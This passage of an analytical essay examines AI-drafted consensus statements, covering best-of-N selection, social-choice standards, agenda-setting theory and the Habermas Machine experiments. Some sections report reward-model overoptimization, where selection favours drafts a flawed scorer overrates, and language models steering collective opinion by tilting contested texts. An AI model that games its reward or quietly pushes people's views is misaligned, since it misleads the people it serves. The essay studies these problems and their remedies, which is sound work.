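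Choosing the best of 16 drafts makes the very best texts 16 times as likely as they are in a single draft. A text that beats 90 per cent of the others becomes 3.3 times as likely, while one in the middle of the range becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 makes every text in the top sixteenth 16 times as likely and never picks any other text.

The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence. To calculate it, take each text the system might output, find how many times likelier selection has made it, take the logarithm, and average over the system's outputs. A result of 0 means that selection has changed nothing. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence from the base is at most:

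> log N − (N − 1)/N

The logarithm is natural. For N = 16 drafts, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84, so a typical output is about six times as likely as before selection. For N = 64, it gives 3.17, so a typical output is about 24 times as likely.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as the exact value. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers, each half the time. Drawing more samples can only raise the chance of the better answer from 50 per cent towards certainty, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with N. Gui and colleagues point out that the bound is usually almost exact for language models, because any particular wording is so improbable.

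Both papers assume a fixed score, but the Habermas Machine chooses a draft by election. The bound still applies if the drafts are independent, because under any voting rule, the probability that the winner belongs to a given set of texts can't exceed the probability that at least one draft does. Best-of-N sampling reaches that limit for the highest-scoring texts.

The example with two answers also applies to group statements. If the model's 16 drafts are all rewordings of two equally common positions, an election can produce a divergence of up to 1.84 in wording but at most 0.69 in position. A divergence calculated from wordings can therefore overstate the vote's effect on which position is chosen. It can also miss differences that readers care about. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that their divergence estimates did not reflect.

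### When the reward model is wrong

Extra drafts are easy to produce, but the benefit of giving voters more to choose from soon levels off. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner of N samples beats a single random sample at most N/(N+1) of the time, as judged by the reward model that picked it. That limit is 94 per cent for 16 samples and 99.8 per cent for 512. Going from 16 to 512 raises it by less than six percentage points, while the ceiling on the chance of a rare flaw rises 32-fold.

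A reward model only approximates what people want, and the more drafts it chooses from, the more likely they are to include one it overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this on reasoning problems with known answers. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy first rose with the number of answers, then fell.

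| Test | Reward model, best result at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last two columns show a remedy called caution. It uses a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. When those predictions are poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the system lowers its score. On two of the three tests, the best policy at N = 512 was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the answer that looked most typical.

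An earlier remedy uses several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five and gave each text the lowest of the five scores, so that a bad text could not win because one model overrated it. They used a larger model in place of human judges and mislabelled a quarter of the training examples to imitate human disagreement. The decline disappeared even with 12,500 samples per question. Averaging the five scores did not eliminate the decline when the labels were noisy, because a single model that badly overrates a text can raise the average.

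These results do not show that 16 drafts are too many. The worst figures come from 512 drafts, and mathematics problems, unlike group statements, have right answers. In the Habermas Machine, real participants also rank the last four statements and can reject one that the reward model overrated, a check that these experiments lack. But participants cannot fix a fault that all four statements share, or choose a draft they would have liked better if the reward model has already thrown it out. As models get cheaper, designers will be tempted to generate more drafts without adding human votes.

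### Is a model close enough to the people it learned from?

A defender of machine drafting could reply that language models learn from human writing, so their drafts are close enough to what people would write. If the statements chosen by vote stay close to what the model usually writes, they should also be close to what people would write.

This reasoning fails for the usual measure of closeness. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that two systems can each be arbitrarily close to the same model and still be infinitely far from each other. In the town, suppose residents never propose the registration fee, and the model proposes it in 1 draft out of 1,000. The model imitates the residents very well, with a divergence of only 0.001. A system that publishes the model's drafts unchanged has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence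 from the residents, because it sometimes publishes a text that they would never write.

Training penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to text that people write, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to text that people never write. Selecting among the model's drafts can then multiply that small probability.

More worryingly, Cohen and colleagues also prove that in a new situation, a system that pursues a reward can get nearly the maximum while staying within a fixed distance of an ideal imitator of people. This is possible because the imitator cannot predict with certainty what people would do in a situation it has never seen, so it assigns some probability to many kinds of behaviour, especially simple ones, and the system can build on that probability. The distance depends on how briefly one can describe the goal and the new situation, not directly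 on the amount of human data. More data helps only by making simple new situations rarer, which happens extremely slowly. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, the researchers found a mild form of the same pattern, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

That theorem concerns a powerful system that pursues its goal over a long lifetime, so it applies only weakly to a vote over 64 drafts. A text with a probability of one in a billion remains extremely unlikely even if the vote makes it 64 times more likely. The first result matters more here because it holds even without a powerful optimizer, as long as the model sometimes writes what residents would not.

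As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what people would do. It exists only in theory, since the exact version would take far too much computation. But a system that writes group statements could do something roughly similar. It could ask the five residents whether any of them would support a course condition before drafting a statement that includes one.

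### Harmful human proposals

People also propose terrible things. Taylor's guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the harm in the base distribution, here the human proposals, so it is reassuring only if that harm is small. *When to use quantilization* explicitly assumes that people may forget to write some dangers into the score but should not often make those same mistakes themselves. If 1 resident in 20 would take the vote away from everyone over 70, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five residents will propose it. Selection then offers little protection unless the others vote the proposal down.

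A model may well write flawed statements less often than residents do, because its developers can train it to avoid insults and test it on thousands of drafts, which they cannot do with residents. For familiar kinds of harm, its flaw rate could be far below the human rate, and might still be lower after multiplying by the factor of 64.

The guarantee also assumes that options can turn out much worse than their scores suggest, but not much better. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be unlimited too, a quantilizer has no guarantee, because the low-scoring options it discards may include the one that mattered most. Only pure imitation then keeps its guarantee. In the town, pure imitation would mean picking one of the residents' texts at random, which is the most conservative process possible but makes no attempt to find common ground.

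Residents can also write harmful texts. The case for using their texts is stronger for flaws that nobody has thought to test for, such as a course condition that shuts out pupils whose school does not offer the course. An organizer cannot measure how often such a flaw occurs, so there is no rate to multiply by 64. Residents can make the same mistake, but if one of them wrote the text, the other four can ask that person what the condition is for.

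## Voting over an unlimited set of possible texts

A vote over 64 drafts can only return one of those drafts. Some voting theorists instead treat every text that anyone could write as a candidate. On this view, generation is a form of selection, because a language model that writes a group statement is picking one text from an enormous set. If so, theorems about elections might apply to machine-written statements.

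Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed the idea of voting over an unlimited set of texts. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually assumes a short, fixed list of options. Their example of this limitation is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. No compromise could win, however popular, because none was on the ballot. Allowing any text removes that restriction, but nobody can rank an unlimited set, so something has to search it and predict what people would think of the results.

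### Two questions for a model

Fish and colleagues have a language model do these jobs by answering two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, the model must estimate how highly a given person would rate a given text. In a generative query, the model receives a group of people and a number r, and must produce the text whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

The number r controls how broad the agreement must be. Suppose five residents would rate one text 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0, and another 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. If r is 3, the first text wins because its third-highest rating is 5, while the second text's is 4. If r is 5, the second text wins because its fifth-highest rating is 3, while the first text's is 0.

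The aim is a slate, a short list of statements that together cover the range of opinion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should stand for 20 people. Fish and colleagues call their standard balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people meets it if somebody can assign every person to one statement, with equal numbers for each up to rounding, so that no group has the following complaint:

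- the group has at least n/k members;
- some possible text would get a rating of at least θ from every member;
- every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

The text in the complaint can be any text, even one nobody has written. The equal numbers matter too. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side represents everyone but makes a nine-to-one split look even. The balanced standard gives the nine people nine-tenths of the slate.

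To choose five statements for 100 people, the procedure that meets the standard first has the model find the text whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It then assigns that text to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the search with the other 80.

A proof by contradiction shows why the procedure works. Suppose 20 people complain that they would all rate some text at least θ, while each rates their assigned statement below θ. When the procedure set aside the first of them, all 20 were still in the pool, so the search could have returned their text. The statement it returned must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating of at least θ. The person set aside with that statement rates it at least θ, which contradicts the complaint.

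### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the model answers every query perfectly. Researchers can test its answers to discriminative queries by comparing its predictions with real ratings. To test its answers to generative queries, they would have to know the best of all possible texts, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such standard.

Each query to the model must also cover enough people. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee balanced representation if each generative query covers at most 16 of them, however many queries it makes. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples of participants are enough if opinions have some structure, meaning that not every subset of people has a text that pleases them and no one else. The sample size needed then doesn't depend on the size of the population. Real opinions probably have such structure,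 so this looks like the less serious of the two limits.

Boehmer and colleagues allow answers to be approximate rather than perfect. Predicted ratings may be off by a fixed amount, and the text that the model returns may please only a fraction of the people whom the best text would please. The guarantee weakens gradually as these errors grow, and the procedure works even if their size is unknown. But participants need that size to judge how strong the guarantee is in their case, and nobody can measure the fraction.

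In practice, the search covered only a handful of drafts. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer generative queries directly, its texts barely changed when r changed. So they used a separate algorithm to group participants with similar views, had the model write a text for each group, and kept the text with the best predicted ratings.

### How people rated the slate

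In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and produced five statements from their answers. As a baseline, they gave GPT-4o all the free-text answers and asked it for five statements. A second sample of 100 residents then rated how well each of the ten statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). For each set of five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

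| | Slate from the procedure | Slate from a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who felt represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People who felt represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |

Both slates did well, and the procedure did only slightly better than a plain prompt. The researchers also checked for complaints by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the procedure's slate and nine for the baseline's, while a violation requires 20. This is evidence in favour of both slates, but each was tested against only five of all the possible rival texts.

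None of the ten statements came from a participant, so the survey can't show whether people would have preferred a slate of human-written ones. Fish and colleagues made that comparison only with predicted ratings. They drew random groups of four participants, had the model write statements for each group, and scored each statement by the predicted rating of the group's least satisfied member. A single machine text scored higher than all four members' own statements 61 per cent of the time, and the best of four machine texts did so 79 per cent of the time. The same model wrote the texts and predicted the ratings, so any preference that affected both its writing and its predictions would inflate these figures.

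For important decisions, the researchers suggest having participants vote on one another's statements alongside the machine's slate. The organizers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds to object to it. This check covers only texts that participants have written, but it relies on real votes instead of on the model.

The standard is weak for a single group statement. When k is 1, only the whole group is large enough to complain, and it can complain only if there is another text that every member would rate higher than any member rates the current one. Any statement that one resident rates "exceptionally" passes, even if the other four detest it.

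### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues look for a standard that does work for one statement. They adapt the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this standard, every group has a right to reject texts in proportion to its size. If 30 per cent of the voters all prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible texts to a given statement, they can block it. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

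"70 per cent of the possible texts" means nothing if the set is infinite, so Chooi and colleagues measure it with the base distribution. A set of texts counts for 70 per cent if the drafter produces a member of it 70 per cent of the time. They also allow a margin, ε. A group blocks a statement if its members all prefer some set of texts to it, and

> probability of that set > 1 − (the group's share of voters) + ε

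A larger ε makes blocking harder. This margin must be positive because, with infinitely many texts, there may always be a slightly better one, and then every statement could be blocked if ε were 0. When ε is positive, the texts in the core always have a combined probability of at least ε.

Finding one is easy. The organizers collect a pool of drafts from the model, pick a voter at random, and remove the draft that voter likes least. They keep picking voters and removing drafts until one is left. With 16 drafts and five residents, each resident would remove three on average.

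The size of the pool depends on the margin and on how certain the organizers want to be, not on the size of the population. For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty, the formula that Chooi and colleagues prove sufficient gives about 10,800 drafts and almost as many removals. A pool of 30 drafts already has a 95 per cent chance of containing a suitable statement, but identifying that statement is much harder. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the work, and Chooi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

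Ordinary cases seem far easier than the worst case. Chooi and colleagues tested several methods on simulated voters, each a language model given a description of an invented American. Each topic had 100 voters and 100 statements, one written in each voter's voice, but each method had access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers calculated the smallest margin at which the chosen statement belonged to the core for all 100 voters, where 0 is a perfect score.

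On abortion, removal by veto averaged 0.0008, the Borda count 0.0075 and the Schulze method 0.0108 (lower is better). Picking a statement at random averaged 0.0609, and counting only first choices did worse, at 0.0865. The researchers also had a GPT model write a new statement instead of choosing one, and they repeated the test with conservative voters only.

| Abortion: average margin needed (lower is better) | All voters | Conservative voters only |
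|---|---|---|
| Removal by veto, from 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, given the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, given descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For a mixed population, the model wrote good common statements even without information about the voters. For conservative voters on abortion, three of its four versions did worse than a random pick, including one that was given every ranking. Chooi and colleagues had expected some decline, because developers train models to suit the general population. But abortion was the extreme case. On the other five topics, every version that was given the conservative voters' statements or descriptions beat a random pick. No real people took part and a model wrote the statements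 in every row, so the table compares choosing a statement with writing one freely, not human authors with machines.

### Ninety-nine neutral drafts and one insult

The proportional veto and the Schulze method can disagree sharply. Consider again the model that insults a minority in one draft out of 100 and is otherwise neutral. Suppose 51 of 100 voters enjoy the insult, 49 don't, and everyone likes all the neutral drafts equally.

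Under the Schulze method, the insult beats each neutral draft by 51 votes to 49, so it wins however many neutral drafts there are.

Under the proportional veto with no margin, a group can block a text if the texts it prefers have a combined probability greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters. Everyone who dislikes the insult prefers all 99 neutral drafts, which have a combined probability of 0.99. Any group of them larger than 1 per cent of the voters can therefore block the insult, so two people out of 100 are enough. With a margin of 0.05, the group must be larger than 6 per cent. The 51 who enjoy the insult cannot block the neutral drafts, because the only text they prefer has a probability of 0.01 and they would need more than 0.49.

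In general, a minority can block the insult only if its share of the voters is larger than the insult's share of the drafts plus the margin. If the model wrote the insult in 40 per cent of drafts, a minority of 30 per cent could not block it. The rule protects people from rare texts, but a model may produce an offensive text often.

This is a problem for the suggestion that the model should draft from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter. If the 51 would all write the insult, it makes up 51 per cent of the drafts, and the other 49 voters can no longer block it. With no margin, the 51 can even block every neutral draft. A neutral drafter protects the minority better, but that protection comes from the drafter's tendencies rather than from anything the voters wrote. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model without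 the later training that turns it into a chatbot, because such models seem more politically moderate.

### Smaller units of choice

In the methods described so far, voters or simulations of them choose among complete statements. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025), a community chooses paragraph by paragraph. Members can propose paragraphs and vote for or against other members' paragraphs at any time, and the document consists of all the paragraphs that currently score above a threshold.

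In one simulation, 20 artificial agents drafted a city's climate policy, and a paragraph needed 70 per cent of the votes cast on it to be included. A paragraph on community gardens was included with 12 votes for and 5 against. One on leaving farming practices alone was excluded with 5 for and 4 against. A third, on gardening workshops, was included with 3 for and none against, although 17 agents had not voted on it.

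Finanser and Talmon prove that no rule can both always give voters the document they like best and eventually settle on a final one, since people can withdraw their votes and start again. They compromise by requiring larger majorities as time passes. For example, after 16 proposals and votes, one such rule cuts the score of a paragraph with 60 per cent support from 0.60 to 0.32.

If people write the paragraphs, every sentence in the document has a human author, but the combined document may say something that nobody proposed. Suppose the five residents vote separately on "16-year-olds should vote in council elections once they have taken a course on local government" and "Schools should not have to add any new courses". Each paragraph might win a majority, but together they would give 16-year-olds a vote that almost none of them could use. Finanser and Talmon leave such contradictions to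 future work.

The smallest practical unit is the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson represent each participant with a model given that person's opinion, and treat the probability it assigns to a token as the participant's support for that token. Blair and Larson propose two standards of fairness.

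Under the egalitarian standard, the best statement is the one that makes the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. The other standard, the "ex-ante core", applies to a lottery over complete statements. A lottery is in the core if no group could assign its proportional share of the probability to statements of its choosing and leave some members better off and none worse off. A lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected benefits is always in the core.

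Suppose only two statements are possible. Four residents value the first at 1 and the second at 0, and Tomasz values them the other way round. If the first has probability p, the product is p⁴ × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.8. Tomasz's statement then has a one in five chance of being drawn. The lottery is fair before the draw, but the town will publish only one statement, and if it is Tomasz's, four of the five residents will reject it. Blair and Larson have no comparable guarantee for single statements.

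Blair and Larson tested the egalitarian search on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each text by its perplexity for the participant it suited least, where lower is better. The search that keeps the four best unfinished statements averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four finished drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's own statements. The comparison is biased towards the search, because the same small Llama model guided the writing and did the scoring, while the Habermas Machine's statements came from another model. When Blair and Larson compared such scores with ratings from 42 people, the correlation was positive but, in their words, "still somewhat low".

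Choosing a text is the same act as writing one when the choice is made token by token or from the set of all possible texts. A statement is therefore still generated even if a fairness rule chooses every word, just as a novelist who selects words from the dictionary still writes the novel.

Selection and generation still differ in whether a candidate existed in a form that participants could read, reject or defend before the choice. Participants could do this with Priya's two sentences, but not with the ten-thousandth text in a mathematical set or with "We support votes for", a fragment from halfway through a search. A fairness rule can make the choice of words more even-handed between the residents, but it cannot make the words something that any of them proposed.

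### Who supplies the candidates

A set may contain every possible text, but in practice voters see only the few that a person or a program puts in front of them. Political scientists call the influence that comes from choosing those options agenda power. Blair and Larson point out that open-ended methods take some of this power from organizers, who no longer fix the list of options, but can give it to the language model. Their own method has the same problem, because a reference model proposes the tokens at every step. In one version it proposes only two at a time. Two choices at each of 100 steps allow more than 10³⁰ different texts, but none of them can include a word that never makes the model's top two.

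*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gave the classic account of agenda power. In it, an official such as a school superintendent, called the setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. When rival proposals compete, the result matches the wishes of the median voter, who has as many people wanting more spending as wanting less. With a single proposal, the result can differ from those wishes because the median voter can't hold out for a better offer.

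*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) states the usual rule that a voter accepts a proposal if it is closer to the voter's ideal than the status quo is. If the status quo is 0 on a scale and the median voter's ideal is 4, the median voter accepts anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as the status quo is. A setter who wants 10 therefore proposes 8 and wins, while a setter who wants 6 can propose exactly that and win.

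The setter can extract more when the fallback is worse. If the status quo were 2, the highest acceptable proposal would be 6. If it were 4, the setter could get no more than 4. Romer and Rosenthal draw a conclusion they call seemingly perverse: most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because that raises the fallback and weakens the threat.

A ballot of machine drafts offers several proposals, which should help. On a scale from 0 (the present law) to 10 (voting at 16 in every election), suppose Tomasz's ideal is 0, Alan's 3, Leila's 4, Priya's 6 and Ruth's 10. Leila is the median, so the draft closest to her position wins in head-to-head votes.

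| Drafts on the ballot | Without "none of these" | With "none of these" (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8, if Leila accepts a tie |
| 9, 9.5 and 10 | 9 | None of these |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 7, 8 and 9, plus Leila's own text at 4 | 4 | 4 |

Writing several drafts helps only if they differ in the right direction. If each draft has a one in ten chance of being near 4, 16 independent drafts have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one that is. If the chance for each draft is one in 1,000, even 64 drafts have only a 6 per cent chance.

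A language model that consistently tilts its drafts has much the same effect as a setter with a preference, even though it has no budget to maximize. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several families systematically push texts on contested topics in one direction when drafting or improving them. It also examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, the explanations leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions X gave the model. Whoever writes a drafting system's instructions may therefore be the real setter.

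The analogy is limited because the setter in the theory knows every voter's ideal and aims for the last acceptable point, whereas a tilted model may overshoot and lose, or land closer to the middle than it needed to. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) himself describes the original model as extremely restrictive and notes that predictions also depend on the voting rules, what people know and how far ahead they look. So the figure of 8 is a warning about how far a drafter could go, but it doesn't predict where machine drafts will land.

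Perfect queries would not remove agenda power either. Fish and colleagues allow the model to break ties arbitrarily, and on a seven-point scale many texts will tie. Two statements could earn the same ratings from all five residents while differing on something none of them had considered, such as whether the course costs money. The model then decides that point, and no rule based on the residents' ratings can distinguish the two statements.

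### Critiques and "none of these"

Participants in the Habermas Machine can explain what is wrong with a draft, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot do. Suppose the first winner is at 8, Leila writes that it goes too far, and the model writes a new draft at 6. The group then chooses between the two, and 6 wins. As long as opinions lie on a single scale, this vote can only bring the result closer to Leila's position or leave it where it was. Critiques therefore reduce agenda power if the model acts on them, but if it ignores Leila's critique and returns a draft at 7.9, the group gets 7.9.

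Most statements cover several issues, which can let the drafter gain from repeated redrafting. For example, suppose three residents share a £90 fund equally, and a setter proposes a series of changes. Each change needs two of the three votes, and the residents consider only the next change when they vote.

| | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £30 | £30 | £30 | £0 |
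| First change (A and B gain) | £40 | £40 | £0 | £10 |
| Second change (A and C gain) | £50 | £0 | £10 | £30 |
| Third change (B and C gain) | £0 | £10 | £20 | £60 |

A majority approved every step, and all three residents ended up worse off than they began. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that even when voters think ahead, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point if it can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote and the issues are rich enough. The Habermas Machine has only one round of redrafting, and its model does not plan a sequence of offers. But the theorem is a reason not to assume that more rounds always give participants more control.

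The option to reject everything limits what a drafter can obtain. In the town, it keeps residents from accepting any draft above 8, but it doesn't prevent a ballot of 7, 8 and 9. The limit also depends on how bad rejection would be. If the council will ignore residents who fail to agree on a statement, they may accept a text well above 8.

Uncertainty can weaken voters further. Lupia (1992) identifies conditions under which a monopoly setter can force voters who are not fully informed to choose between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy, even if neither is close to what the median voter wants. Residents who can't tell what a draft would mean in practice are in a similar position, especially if the model that wrote the draft also wrote the arguments for it.

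Uncertainty on the setter's side has the opposite effect. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who does not know what will be vetoed and can offer a menu of options. When the risk of a veto is serious, the proposer may do best by offering everything between the status quo and its own ideal, and the person with the veto often gets exactly what they want. That result depends on the proposer fearing rejection. The risk of residents voting no does not lead a model to widen its range of drafts, though an organizer who needs their approval could instruct it to.

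Of the remedies in the town, only putting Leila's own text on the ballot brings the result all the way to 4. It works even if every machine draft is tilted, and it requires no knowledge of how the model behaves. But somebody near the middle has to write a text that others can support, and people who write opinions for themselves often don't try to. An organizer could ask each resident for a second text, written for the whole group, and put those on the ballot with the machine's drafts.

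## Experiments with people: acceptance and closeness to their opinions

Acceptance and closeness need separate tests, because a group may like a statement that goes beyond anything its members wrote, or dislike one that sticks to their words. In the largest set of experiments on group statements, Tessler and colleagues ran the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK. These experiments offer good evidence on acceptance but much weaker evidence on closeness.

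### The machine against a human mediator

In one experiment, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. In each round, which had no critique stage, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

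Participants also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated them higher for quality. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but the difference in agreement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

The machine's lead is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. As *habermas machine* points out, they came from the same pool as the other participants. The machine could also choose among 16 drafts, while a mediator had a few minutes to write a single text.

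Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They were also less likely to think that these statements expressed the writer's own opinion. But they saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. According to the article's abstract, the machine did better on "perceived fairness", which is hard to reconcile with that result unless fairness means keeping the writer's own opinion out.

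This experiment compared new texts by two writers, so it can't show whether the groups would have preferred a text that one member had written for the whole group and the others had voted for. The 2022 predecessor's test against members' own opinions came closer to that comparison, but the members hadn't written those opinions for the whole group.

### The group's text or one's own

At the end of each round, participants chose the text that best expressed their current view. They picked the final group statement 66.6 per cent of the time and their own original opinion 33.3 per cent.

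Some participants who chose the AI's statement over their own had changed their minds, which would make their original text out of date. But participants reported no change of view 60.3 per cent of the time. If the same people answered both questions, then at least 27 per cent of the time participants must have chosen the AI's statement without having changed their view.

This is good evidence that people can recognize their own view in a text they did not write. The designers report that participants also usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view.

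The comparison gives the group statement an advantage, though, because participants wrote their own paragraphs in five minutes, before seeing any other view, while the final statement had been through several votes and usually a round of criticism. The question also offers only two texts, so participants can choose one without agreeing with all of it. In the invented town, Priya might choose the group statement because it explains her position on council elections better than she did, and still want to remove the school course.

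### Votes, fine-tuning and critiques

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Tessler and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Groups ranked statements from four versions:

| | With a simulated election | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned writer** | Full system | One draft from the fine-tuned model |
| **Original writer** | Election among the original model's drafts | One draft from the original model |

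The designers credit the simulated election that chose among drafts, more than the fine-tuning of the model that wrote them, with producing statements that people endorsed. But nobody had trained the reward model to check whether a draft's claims came from the participants. If a course condition makes a draft more popular, the election favours that draft even if no resident proposed the condition.

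The ranking of the four versions also varied between votes. In the session on compulsory voting, the full system's statement won the first vote, but a statement from the version without a simulated election won the vote after the critiques.

The critiques also improved acceptance. Across three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the first winner 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured the revised winner only because it came later and had taken them more effort. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. Some of the revised statements came from a model that had received those critiques, and others from a model that had not. Participants ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

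That result is about closeness as well as acceptance, because it shows that what people wrote at this stage changed the text in ways they liked. It doesn't show that the model met any particular objection, since Alan's group could prefer a revision that answers Leila's complaint but not his.

### How the researchers measured closeness

For their main measure of closeness, Tessler and colleagues turned texts into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, here 768 of them, that a program calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The analysis had four steps:

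1. Calculate embeddings for every opinion and group statement.
2. Do the same for a plain yes and a plain no to the question, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes."
3. Draw a straight line from the no to the yes.
4. Find the point on that line closest to each text. How far along the line it lies is the text's position score.

With the no at 0 and the yes at 1, the score is:

> position score = (t − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|²

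Here t, n and y are the embeddings of the text, the no and the yes, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

The scores had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' own ratings of how far they agreed, so the scores account for about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

The researchers found that 96 per cent of group statements scored between the lowest and highest opinions in their group. They then used regression across many groups to estimate how much weight the statements gave to the minority. Suppose the four residents who would accept some change score 0.7 on average and Tomasz scores 0.1. A statement that scores 0.58 gives Tomasz a weight of 0.2, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. This weight equals his share of the group. A statement that scores 0.46 gives him a weight of 0.4.

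On average, minorities made up 29 per cent of a group. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticizes it, and the revision then moves towards the minority. At least on the yes-or-no question, then, the machine's statements reflected more than the majority's view.

### What the position score leaves out

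The score uses only one of the embedding's 768 directions, the one from the no to the yes. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the no at (0, 0) and the yes at (10, 0). A statement supporting voting at 16 in council elections might be at (6, 1), and a version that adds the condition of a compulsory school course might be at (6, 7). Both score 0.6 because the condition changes only the second number, which doesn't affect the score. The two statements therefore count as the same compromise.

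Something similar could happen with the statement on compulsory voting. No participant suggested its proposal to raise turnout without compulsion, but on a scale from "Voting should not be compulsory" to "Voting should be compulsory", the proposal would probably look like an ordinary, moderate no.

The test behind the 96 per cent figure is also easier to pass than it sounds. An opinion written by a sixth person from the same population, who had not seen the other five opinions, would have the highest or lowest of the six scores a third of the time. It would therefore fall within the range of the other five two-thirds of the time. A text such as "There are good arguments on both sides" would probably fall within the range even more often in divided groups.

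Vagueness also complicates the minority weights. If the model makes a statement less definite, the statement's score may move towards the middle, which counts as more weight for Tomasz. But the statement may still leave out his reason for keeping the voting age at 18, which is that he would have voted the way his father told him to.

The designers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, since common ground often involves new ideas and framings that go beyond the sum of the original opinions. I think this describes good mediation fairly, but it also means that a statement can succeed by their standard because it contains something nobody wrote. Analyses of novelty are in the article's supplementary materials, but the figures of 96 per cent, 0.29 and 0.36 all depend only on position.

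### Changes of mind

A statement can also end up close to people's views because their views have moved towards it. Before and after the sessions, Tessler and colleagues calculated each group's agreement, the percentage of members on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. In the three main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first of these, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

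The researchers also tested whether people had changed their views just because they learned what others thought. They had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statements, and agreement in these groups did not change.

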